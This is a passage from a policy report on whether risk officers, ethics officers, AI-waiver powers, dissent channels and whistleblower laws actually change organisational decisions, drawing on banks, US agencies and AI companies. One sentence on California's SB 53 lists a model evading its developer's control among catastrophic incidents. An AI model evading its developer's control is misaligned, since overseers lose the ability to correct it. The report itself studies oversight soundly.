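The civil rights office had even less protection. In early 2025, its staff saw mass dismissals elsewhere in the government and tried to avoid being dismissed themselves. ProPublica reported that they avoided words that Trump's appointees might dislike, hesitated to open complaints on controversial subjects, and described their work as keeping the department out of legal trouble. Noem shut the office down anyway on 21 March. A spokeswoman said that it and two related offices had often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations".

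Schlanger had described a trade in which an office gives up some commitment to keep some influence. Here the staff gave up the commitment and got nothing for it. They could not have known that in advance, and a more defiant office would surely have closed too, but the staff might have opened a few more investigations first. In *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, written after the closure, Schlanger replied to the spokeswoman that slowing down abusive operations was "the whole point". She accepts that her former office could never stop something the leadership was determined to do. But it helped write rules against sexual abuse in immigration detention, and its staff raised the alarm when the first Trump administration separated families at the border without recording where it had sent the children.

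Civil rights groups sued, and the department told the court in May 2025 that it would keep a much smaller office. The office had 147 full-time employees in January 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, a timeline of the cuts. Its staff fell to as few as nine, and was about 40 according to court records that The Guardian reviewed in March 2026. According to the same records, the office directly investigated 3% of the complaints it received, compared with 20% in the past. People must now complain in English through a website, so these figures probably leave out some people with grievances. In May 2026 the department closed the separate office that investigated abuse in immigration detention.

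Homeland Security's civil rights office still exists on paper, so an outsider who checked only whether the department had a civil rights officer would find that it did.

### Who can waive the safeguards on government AI

Federal agencies also have chief AI officers, whose job combines some of the adviser's role with authority. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep people in charge of it and give those it affects a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these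 requirements. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

The chief AI officer can waive any of these precautions for a particular system if she determines in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". She must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. This power is close to the reverse of a veto, because the rules stop a non-compliant system unless she lets it go ahead.

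There are good reasons to let someone grant waivers. A hospital, for example, might do more harm by switching off a useful diagnostic tool than by running it for another month without a finished assessment. But the White House has described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and expects them to speed up their agencies' use of AI, so an officer who refuses a waiver may be working against her own targets. Jared Kaplan has a similar conflict at Anthropic.

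There is little public evidence on how often chief AI officers have granted waivers. A short list of waivers would not prove that the officers were strict, because an agency doesn't need one if it decides that a system isn't high-impact or runs it as a limited pilot. Under the previous rules, several agencies, including Homeland Security, got extra time for systems that did not yet comply.

More basically, auditors have found that agencies don't always know what AI they have. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with lists of their AI uses had left out information or got it wrong. A chief AI officer can't apply the rules to a system she doesn't know about. In January 2026 the inspector general for Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to track risks to patients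 from the AI chat tools its clinicians were using. Officials had authorised the tools without coordinating with the service's centre for patient safety.

A year earlier, in January 2025, Homeland Security's inspector general had concluded that the department needed to do more to make sure it used AI appropriately. The department agreed to all 20 of his recommendations. Two months later it dismissed nearly everyone in its civil rights office, whose legal duties included advising on new programmes before they began.

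## Do chief risk, compliance and ethics officers reduce risk?

Banks publish far more data about themselves than government departments or AI companies do. Investors price bank shares every trading day, and regulators collect details of banks' loans and trades. Many banks have appointed a *chief risk officer*, an executive who oversees risk across all of a bank's businesses. Researchers can therefore check whether banks became safer after appointing one, which they can't yet do for safety officers at AI companies.

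Individual cases point both ways. JPMorgan Chase had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of the previous year, according to Banking Dive. The vacancy may have contributed to the failure, or a badly run bank may be slow to fill such a post. Larger samples help show which pattern is more common, but most of the research still leaves cause and effect uncertain.

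### Risk officers and risky derivatives

Around 2000, US regulators tried to make banks more careful, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. But the banks then sharply increased their holdings of new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue that the risk officers helped cause the increase.

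Pernell and colleagues studied the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives: privately agreed options and swaps, and credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will pay. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

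If these banks had been expanding all their trading, their use of futures and forwards should have grown too. But a bank that planned to move into credit derivatives had a good reason to appoint a risk officer first, and it is hard to rule this out from holdings. Holdings are also a rough measure of risk, because a bank can use a swap to protect itself.

Pernell and her co-authors offer two explanations. The first is that risk officers wanted higher returns. Risk managers gained influence in the 1980s, when banks faced repeated crises, and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when some banks wondered why they needed risk managers. They responded by promising to help banks earn more, and their aim became to maximise *risk-adjusted returns*, meaning profit relative to the risk a bank takes to earn it. Someone with this aim sees a large financial cushion as wasted money. According to Newswise,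 Pernell thinks risk officers saw derivatives as a way to raise a bank's risk to the limit the rules allowed.

The other explanation is moral licensing, which Pernell, Jung and Dobbin apply to whole organisations. They suggest that once a bank had appointed someone to watch its risks, its trading desk managers felt entitled to watch their own less closely. Delegation could have the same result, since a manager may assume the risk officer will catch her mistakes. Telling her nobody else is checking would correct that assumption, but might do little to reduce a feeling of entitlement.

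Either way, the effect can cancel out a good officer's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders propose 100 dangerous trades a year and desk managers stop 60 of them. The bank then appoints a risk officer who stops half of the dangerous trades that get past the managers. If the managers stay as careful as before, 40 trades reach her and 20 go through. If they relax and stop only 20, then 80 reach her and 40 go through, as many as before she arrived, even though her records show that she stopped 40. If the managers stop fewer than 20, her appointment has made the bank less safe.

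A bank could deal with the first problem by choosing an officer who cares more about preventing disaster than about returns. Licensing would remain a problem and might get worse, since people probably relax most when they trust the person checking. Canada complicates this account, because many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives. If licensing followed automatically from the appointment, we would expect Canadian managers to have relaxed too. Pernell wonders whether Canadian officers had different aims, or whether chief executives and investors kept them in line better.

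### Banks that had no choice

The Dodd-Frank Act, enacted in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, gave researchers a better test. The Act and its implementing rules required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply. Some would probably not have made these changes by choice, so there is much less reason to worry that only cautious or only ambitious banks appointed risk officers.

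In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, for a total of 980 annual observations. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

One of their methods, *difference-in-differences*, compares how much two groups change. The main analysis of risk committees included 52 banks covered by the law. When it passed, 14 of these did not meet the requirement and 38 already had a committee. As an invented example, suppose the typical daily movement in share prices fell from 3% to 2% at the 14 banks and from 3.2% to 2.1% at the other 38. The fall was 1 percentage point at the 14 banks but 1.1 points at the 38, which did not have to create a committee, so the new committees would seem to have had no effect. The comparison removes the influence of anything that affected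 both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis.

In the actual data, risk fell both at banks that already had a committee and at those that didn't. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. After the researchers controlled for other differences between banks, those that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up with risk about 23% higher than expected from the comparison. However, the law forced only four banks in the sample to appoint one, and the effect disappears if 2008 and 2009 are left out.

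Difference-in-differences also assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is doubtful here. During the crisis, risk rose more at banks that already had a committee or officer, so it had further to fall afterwards. This could hide a benefit at the banks that the law forced to act.

The other method, *regression discontinuity*, compares banks just above and just below the size limit after the law took effect. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets needs a risk committee and one with $9.5 billion does not, but the two are otherwise similar. A sudden drop in risk at $10 billion would therefore be good evidence that committees reduce risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant drop. But to get enough banks, they had to include those with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, and banks at the two ends of that range are quite different. They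 had only three usable banks around the $50 billion limit, so they could not use this method to test the effect of chief risk officers.

They later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 tests, summarised in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). The required committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction. The 14% looks like more than that, but the tests reuse the same small group of banks, so they are more like repeated analyses of one experiment.

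With so few banks forced to change, these studies could easily miss a modest benefit. They are better evidence against a large one.

Risk did fall across the sample after the law passed. The law may have helped, but share prices had been exceptionally volatile during the crisis and would probably have calmed down anyway. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the fall remained significant in their tests of risk committees but not in their test of risk officers.

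*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, an article in the Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis, also finds no reduction in risk at banks that the Act forced to create a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily showed lower risk, especially if the committee's members had more expertise. But a board that wants to control risk will probably do several things about it at once, so the committee may account for only part of the difference. Interviews for the article suggest that risk committees actively monitor management, although tasks required by regulators leave them less time for it. The interviews are weaker evidence than the figures on risk, because committee chairs are unlikely to say that they simply approve whatever management proposes.

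### The power behind the title

A bank can appoint a risk officer and then ignore her. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, therefore tried to measure how strong and independent a bank's risk managers were. They studied 72 large US banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and built an index from six facts about each:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or someone in an equivalent post
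- whether that person was an executive officer of the bank
- whether she was among its five highest-paid executives
- how her pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board committee responsible for risk had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined these six facts into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighting that best captures how banks differ on all of them. They therefore did not have to decide how much each fact should count.

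The main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. A bank with a score one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical gap between banks, had 5.4% to 13.2% less tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. For an average bank, that would mean a fall of about 4.4% to 4.1% on those days instead of 4.7%. The larger estimate comes from a model that compares each bank with itself in other years, so it can't be due to a permanent difference between cautious and aggressive banks.

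Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and less tail risk during it. An initial link between higher scores and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the biggest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

By the study's broad definition, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them did by 2008. They still fared very differently in the financial crisis, so merely having a chief risk officer can't explain why some did better.

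It is harder to say whether the officers' power explains this. A bank that has just had a scare may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time, which would make the promotion look like the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests that suggest such scares don't fully explain the result, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. They also found signs that culture matters, with some banks apparently tolerating more risk and giving their risk managers less power. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

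The officer's reporting line may also matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and a higher return on equity than other banks. Those whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse than other banks. Most of the other risk arrangements in the study had no significant relation to performance.

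Aebi and his co-authors suggest that chief executives and risk officers may have conflicting interests, since a strong chief executive can bring growth in good times but large losses in bad ones. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to raise objections with the person whose plans she opposes. But a board that asks to hear from the risk officer directly was probably already more worried about risk. The study also covers only a crisis, when caution is an advantage. In a boom, a strong risk officer may hold a bank's returns below those of laxer rivals, which shareholders may not welcome. Some boards also seem to have pushed their banks to take more risk before 2007, and reporting directly to such a board would not help a risk officer much.

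### Power to do what?

These findings suggest that appointing a risk officer does little to reduce risk unless the officer has power. The evidence that the appointment alone does little is much stronger than the evidence that power helps. The Dodd-Frank appointments come fairly close to an experiment, while the studies that link power to safety compare banks that mostly chose how much power to give their risk officers.

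Two findings also don't fit the rule well. The officers that Dodd-Frank required were supposed to report directly to the board's risk committee, an arrangement similar to the one associated with better results in the crisis, but there is no sign that they made their banks safer. Four banks are too few to settle the matter, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether the officers actually reported to the committee. The law may also have given officers access to directors who had little interest in what they said.

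Pernell's results are the bigger problem. She says banks promoted their risk experts to executives and gave them "a lot more power", and that these executives then encouraged the use of risky derivatives. Those promotions would have raised the same banks' scores on Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk functions. A bank might hold more derivatives because it has a capable risk officer, and still lose less on its worst days. But if Pernell and her co-authors are right about the officers' aims, giving a risk officer more power makes a bank safer only when the officer is trying to make it safer. An officer who wants to use up the safety margin will probably do so more effectively with more power.

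Officers with the same title can also see the job quite differently. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk departments that wanted an expert voice in important business decisions, and others that tried to build risk into how the bank measured its performance. Studies that only record whether a bank has a chief risk officer treat both kinds the same.

### Ethics and compliance officers

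Ethics and compliance officers are supposed to make sure that employees obey the law and the company's standards. Many large companies created these posts after corporate scandals in the 1980s and 1990s and the laws that followed. Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014) interviewed 40 such officers for *Legitimating the legitimate*. Companies had hired most of them because outsiders doubted the company's ethics, but the officers then found that their own colleagues questioned the need for them.

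Appointing an ethics officer can reassure regulators and customers before she has done anything, but she then has to persuade managers. Den Nieuwenboer told Diepenbrock (2017), in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*, that managers tend to assume they "don't hire crooks" and so have little to worry about. *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, a later study by den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, found that colleagues see ethics officers as a threat and that the officers feel threatened in return.

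Some officers avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles, as ethics staff at technology companies also do. Others justified their budgets with figures, such as the number of employees trained or calls to the ethics hotline, which they need because the best result of their work is that nothing goes wrong.

The figures are ambiguous, however, as den Nieuwenboer herself points out. Suppose a company has 100 cases of misconduct a year and employees report 10% of them, so the hotline gets 10 calls. A good ethics officer reduces misconduct to 60 cases and persuades employees to report 30% of them, so the hotline gets 18 calls. Misconduct has fallen by 40%, but calls have risen by 80%, and a sceptical manager could conclude that the officer has made things worse. An officer who frightened employees into silence could claim success because calls fell, even if misconduct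 rose.

Interviews like these help explain why the job is difficult, but they can't measure how much misconduct the officers prevent. Diepenbrock cites major scandals at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, where employees cut corners under pressure to meet targets, as evidence that having an ethics officer doesn't guarantee good conduct. That is true, but a guarantee is too high a standard. A better test would compare misconduct at similar companies before and after they appointed an officer, using a measure that doesn't depend on employees' willingness to report it.

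### How far do banks resemble AI companies?

Banks and AI companies both make money by taking risks that outsiders find hard to judge, and both can leave other people to bear part of the harm from a disaster. Their officers' purposes are less alike. A bank has to take risks to make money, so a risk officer may be doing her job well when she approves more of them. Someone who joined an AI company to prevent a catastrophe is less likely to see a safety margin as wasted money. The bank studies did not select officers who were personally committed to preventing harm, so they may underestimate what a safety-minded insider could do in the same post. But bank risk managers gained their influence by helping banks through crises, and they changed their aims after several good years in which caution seemed unnecessary.

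In other ways, the comparison with banks is too favorable to AI companies. Bank risk officers can draw on decades of records of defaults and losses, while AI safety officers must judge new models from tests that may be only months old. Even the tail risk in Ellul and Yerramilli's study is an average over roughly the 13 worst trading days of each year, so banks get regular practice at managing it. An officer who is good at limiting losses of that kind may be no better than anyone else at preventing a kind of disaster that has never happened.

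Banks also answer to government supervisors. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2023) studied a 2018 law that loosened the oversight of some large US banks, and found that risk and profitability both rose at the affected banks. The data run to the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic began to disturb markets, which may explain some of the increase. But if the banks' own risk officers had been enough to control risk, looser supervision should have made little difference. AI companies have much less outside supervision than banks, which makes it easier for them to appoint a safety officer and then ignore her.

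Licensing probably applies to AI companies better than the other findings do, because it depends on how colleagues react to being checked and has little to do with banking. An AI company could look for it in its own records by counting the serious faults that product teams found themselves and those that safety staff found later, both before and after it created a safety post. If the product teams' share fell, they may have started leaving the checking to somebody else.

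## Do internal dissent channels change decisions?

Unlike risk officers and inspectors general, most people who notice a danger at work aren't employed to raise objections, and their managers may not want to hear them. A *dissent channel* gives these employees an official way to object to someone above their manager. It can bring senior leaders information that the managers in between would have filtered out, and it leaves a written record of the warning. Its rules normally forbid retaliation.

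A direct channel to the top adds little if employees are afraid to use it. In an example with invented numbers, a warning has to pass through four managers, each of whom passes on 70% of the warnings she hears, so about 24% reach the top. If one in ten employees is willing to use a direct channel for the warnings that managers block, the total rises to 32%, and if half are willing, it rises to 62%. Leaders can still reject the warnings that reach them.

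In *Stifling Dissent* (2020), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reviewed dissent channels at six federal agencies. Some channels only report dissent to leaders, who usually send an answer. The best known of these is the State Department's. Others resolve dissent by requiring someone to investigate the objection and rule on it, and one of the main ones is at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

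### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970 a group of American diplomats, about 50 by most accounts, signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and the letter leaked. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, President Nixon phoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the State Department fire the signers. The department kept them, and in February 1971 it gave its officers a right to dissent. It formally created the Dissent Channel in April 1972. Early instructions emphasised that dissent should stay "in-house", at least at first. The historian Hannah Gurman, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), argues that the channel let the department encourage dissent while reducing the threat it feared most, that diplomats would publicly repudiate its policy.

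The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017) explains that any US citizen who works for the department can send a message through the channel. The secretary of state's policy planning staff passes it to the secretary and a few other senior officials. The staff acknowledges the message within two working days and must send the author a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Nobody has to investigate the objection or act on it.

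Diplomats sent almost nine dissent messages a year on average between 1972 and 2017. Only a handful affected policy, according to the Foreign Service Journal. Berndt and Holzer see more influence, writing that messages have shifted timelines, prompted reviews and changed how leaders thought about the same problem years later. They may be right, but most of the messages are secret, and both work for the State Department, where Holzer used to oversee the channel. The Congressional Research Service found one message that seems to have mattered a lot, a 1992 dissent on Bosnia that some credit as an impetus for the Dayton peace agreement three years later.

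In 2016, 51 diplomats signed an internal dissent memo urging military strikes against the Syrian government, and the memo leaked. John Kerry, then secretary of state, met several of the signatories and reportedly sympathised, but President Obama did not change his policy. Kerry could not have ordered the strikes himself, so persuading him was not enough to change the decision.

In January 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a memo against President Trump's first ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. This memo leaked as well, and the White House press secretary said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". The administration replaced the order that March, but only after federal courts had blocked it.

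The third and most urgent warning came on 13 July 2021, when 23 Americans at the embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left at the end of August. They wanted the evacuation of Afghans who had helped the United States to begin by 1 August. The White House announced evacuation flights one day after the cable, too soon for it to have been the main cause, and the first passengers landed in the United States on 30 July. The flights carried far fewer people than needed to leave, and the Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, later told senators that he had factored what he read and heard into his thinking and actions. He may well have done so, but the administration also feared that a large evacuation would bring the government down sooner, which gave it a reason to hold back even if it believed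 the warning.

This is a poor record, but it probably makes internal dissent look less effective than it is. Diplomats generally use the channel after they have failed to persuade anyone in meetings and memos, so it is used for the hardest cases. The channel has also worked better on questions that matter less to a president. In 2013 David Holmes complained that overlapping offices for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hampering American diplomacy, and senior officials reconsidered the arrangement. POGO reports that Joseph Cassidy, who objected to the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, heard long afterwards that his memo had merit but "not enough to stop 'the train moving down the tracks'".

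The rules forbid reprisals, but the department has done little to punish people who broke them. In 1978 its grievance board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer whom his superiors had pushed into retirement. The board removed several bad ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador kept his post for three more years. Diplomats who don't win promotion within a set time lose their jobs, so a supervisor can end a career without mentioning the dissent.

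The State Department's dissent channel still exists in 2026. The department tells job applicants that they may present dissenting views internally, but its orientation for new staff no longer mentions the channel, according to New York Times reporting summarised in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*. AlterNet also cites Politico's finding that promotion now depends partly on "fidelity" to the administration's goals. Ten officers won an award from the diplomats' professional association for a 2025 cable opposing the dismantling of the foreign aid agency, USAID. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which the association publishes, credits the cable with prompting inquiries in Congress, but the administration dismantled the agency anyway. Andrea Capellán, one of the ten, said that the secretary of state had publicly denied that the cable existed,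 which, if true, means the channel did not even get the officers' objection acknowledged.

### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Since 2006, a separate non-concurrence process has covered decisions still in draft.

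Under the NRC's directive (2023), a differing opinion normally goes to a panel of at least three people with relevant expertise, from outside the chain of command where possible. The employee who raised it can suggest names for one of the seats. The panel agrees with her on a summary of the issues, reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report. An office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies then decides and must explain the decision to her. She can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports to them.

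This is much more than a diplomat gets, but the agency's managers still control the result. The objector's nominee is only one of three panel members, which isn't enough to give her a friendly majority, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes in *NRC's Decision Making*. The panel can only recommend, and the person who decides may run the office whose work the objector is disputing.

NRC staff filed 28 differing opinions in the decade after 2004, and the agency decided 24 of them (NRC, 2014), but those figures don't show how many objectors won. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. In 2019 another employee lost his case about reactor fuel but appealed,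 and the executive director thanked him for "several important changes" to the agency's processes. POGO found that it was not uncommon for objections to result in clarified or revised policies. Peck's defeat does not by itself prove that the process is biased, because clarifying a policy is much less burdensome for the agency than closing a power plant, and an objection to a plant's operation also needs stronger evidence.

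The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published an unusual amount about how objectors fare. In its 2014 review, all nine objectors who answered a survey said management had heard their views, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. But the agency sent the survey only to the 12 objectors who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left in disgust. People who used the non-concurrence process were less positive. In a 2013 survey, three quarters of respondents reported worse performance ratings afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work and 25% thought they had missed a promotion (Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014)).

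An employee can get a fair hearing from a panel and still be punished by the supervisor who rates her. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found in 2010 that several employees had received lower ratings right after filing a non-concurrence (a formal objection), but could not show that the filing was the reason. A 2016 survey that critics sometimes cite deserves little weight. In it, 100% of those who had filed differing opinions reported negative consequences, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* warns that the figure could come from a single respondent.

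The share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, according to the agency's own study of reprisal, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). But about a third still believed in 2015 that using either process would hurt a career. The study found signs of only about five formal complaints of reprisal in three years, and its data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. The number of complaints is weak evidence either way, because someone who fears reprisal for objecting will also fear it for complaining about reprisal.

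In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for deciding a differing opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the agency's two dissent processes about ten times a year or less, and that Mike King, the executive director for operations, thinks many of the issues are "not all that safety significant". Reviewers will now work on each case full time, which should speed up decisions, and a quick answer is more useful to an objector than one that comes after everyone has moved on. But the agency will also use a new screening tool to rank cases by their importance for safety, and will spend less effort on those that rank low. An engineer often objects because she thinks her colleagues have underestimated a danger. If the screeners share her colleagues' view, her case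 will get less attention even if she is right.

### Could someone be assigned to disagree?

If speaking up is risky, an organisation might assign someone to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested this approach in experiments published in 2001. They had small groups discuss a problem while one member argued against the majority. In some groups the dissenter appeared to mean it, while in others everyone knew she was playing devil's advocate.

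*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one the group knew agreed with the majority, and one the group knew believed the position she had been assigned. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of the devil's advocates did. In a companion experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Nemeth and her colleagues concluded that role-playing is a poor substitute for authentic dissent. People may feel that they have dealt with the opposing case once someone has argued it as a role.

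The experiments measured what people thought of during a short discussion with no careers at stake, so they can't show how often a sincere objector changes a chief executive's mind. But they do suggest a problem for safety officers, because even a devil's advocate who believed her own argument did worse than a dissenter who hadn't been assigned the role. Colleagues may discount even a safety officer's sincere warnings because they know objecting is her job. The same warning from a product engineer, who has reason to want the launch, could be harder to dismiss, so a good channel would be open to both.

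### What AI companies promised after 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision on shares, though his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the agreements.

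On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after those routes failed.

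That month Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, described using an informal route. He had sent some directors a memo calling the company's security inadequate. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this and later cited the memo as a major reason for dismissing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but colleagues who heard about it had a reason to hesitate before writing to a director.

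OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic adopted a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised that no non-disparagement agreement would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the agreement existed. This goes further than a hotline because it protects former employees who talk to journalists. Anthropic's staff could also contact the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously.

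These policies meet part of the letter's requests, but neither included anything like the NRC's panel, where the objector has a say in who reviews her case.

### Whom California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) made some of these protections compulsory from 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not silence or punish a *covered employee* for disclosing information if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also be of a kind listed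 in the Act, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition includes most of the people this report calls safety-minded insiders, but it excludes contractors and a product engineer who happens to discover the same danger. The engineer's warning might carry the most weight with her colleagues. She may have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

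A covered employee can report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so these provisions would do little for someone dismissed for what she told an evaluator such as METR, regardless of what happened in OpenAI's October dismissals.

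Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation and their response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the disclosure. This helps employees because motives are hard to prove. The NRC's inspector general could not link the low ratings to the objections, but under a rule like this the employer would have had to explain the ratings.

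SB 53 also requires these larger companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a breach of the company's own rules as a breach of the law. But a launch can be unwise without breaking those rules. The OpenAI staff who complained about the week of testing for GPT-4o in 2024 would probably have had nothing to report under the law.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it has a companion bill in the House. Both versions have bipartisan support. The bill would protect employees and contractors in any job who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or dangers to public safety. Workers punished for reporting could seek their jobs back and double their lost pay. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will have to be reintroduced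 if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

No AI release in 2026 is publicly known to have changed because of a report through an SB 53 channel. This is only weak evidence that the channels don't work, because the reports are confidential and a company could fix a problem without revealing who raised it. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53. Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised the best-known objection of the year publicly rather than through one of these channels.

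### When a record becomes useful

The State Department and the NRC both show that dissent channels are better at recording and passing on objections than at reversing decisions. A reversal is most likely when the dispute is technical and leaders have not yet committed much to one answer. Some disputes about AI models are like this, such as whether a test for dangerous abilities was sound. A dispute over whether to delay an announced launch is more like the ones diplomats have lost.

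A record can still help later if somebody with power gets to read it. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat, used the Dissent Channel to criticise American policy before and during that year's crisis in Cyprus. A House committee demanded his memo in 1975, but Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, persuaded it to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. The department released the original more than 30 years later, after losing a lawsuit. The House had more success with the Kabul cable. In 2023, after its foreign affairs committee threatened to hold Blinken in contempt, the department let members read a copy without the signers' names. The evacuation was over by then, so they could use the cable only to assign blame.

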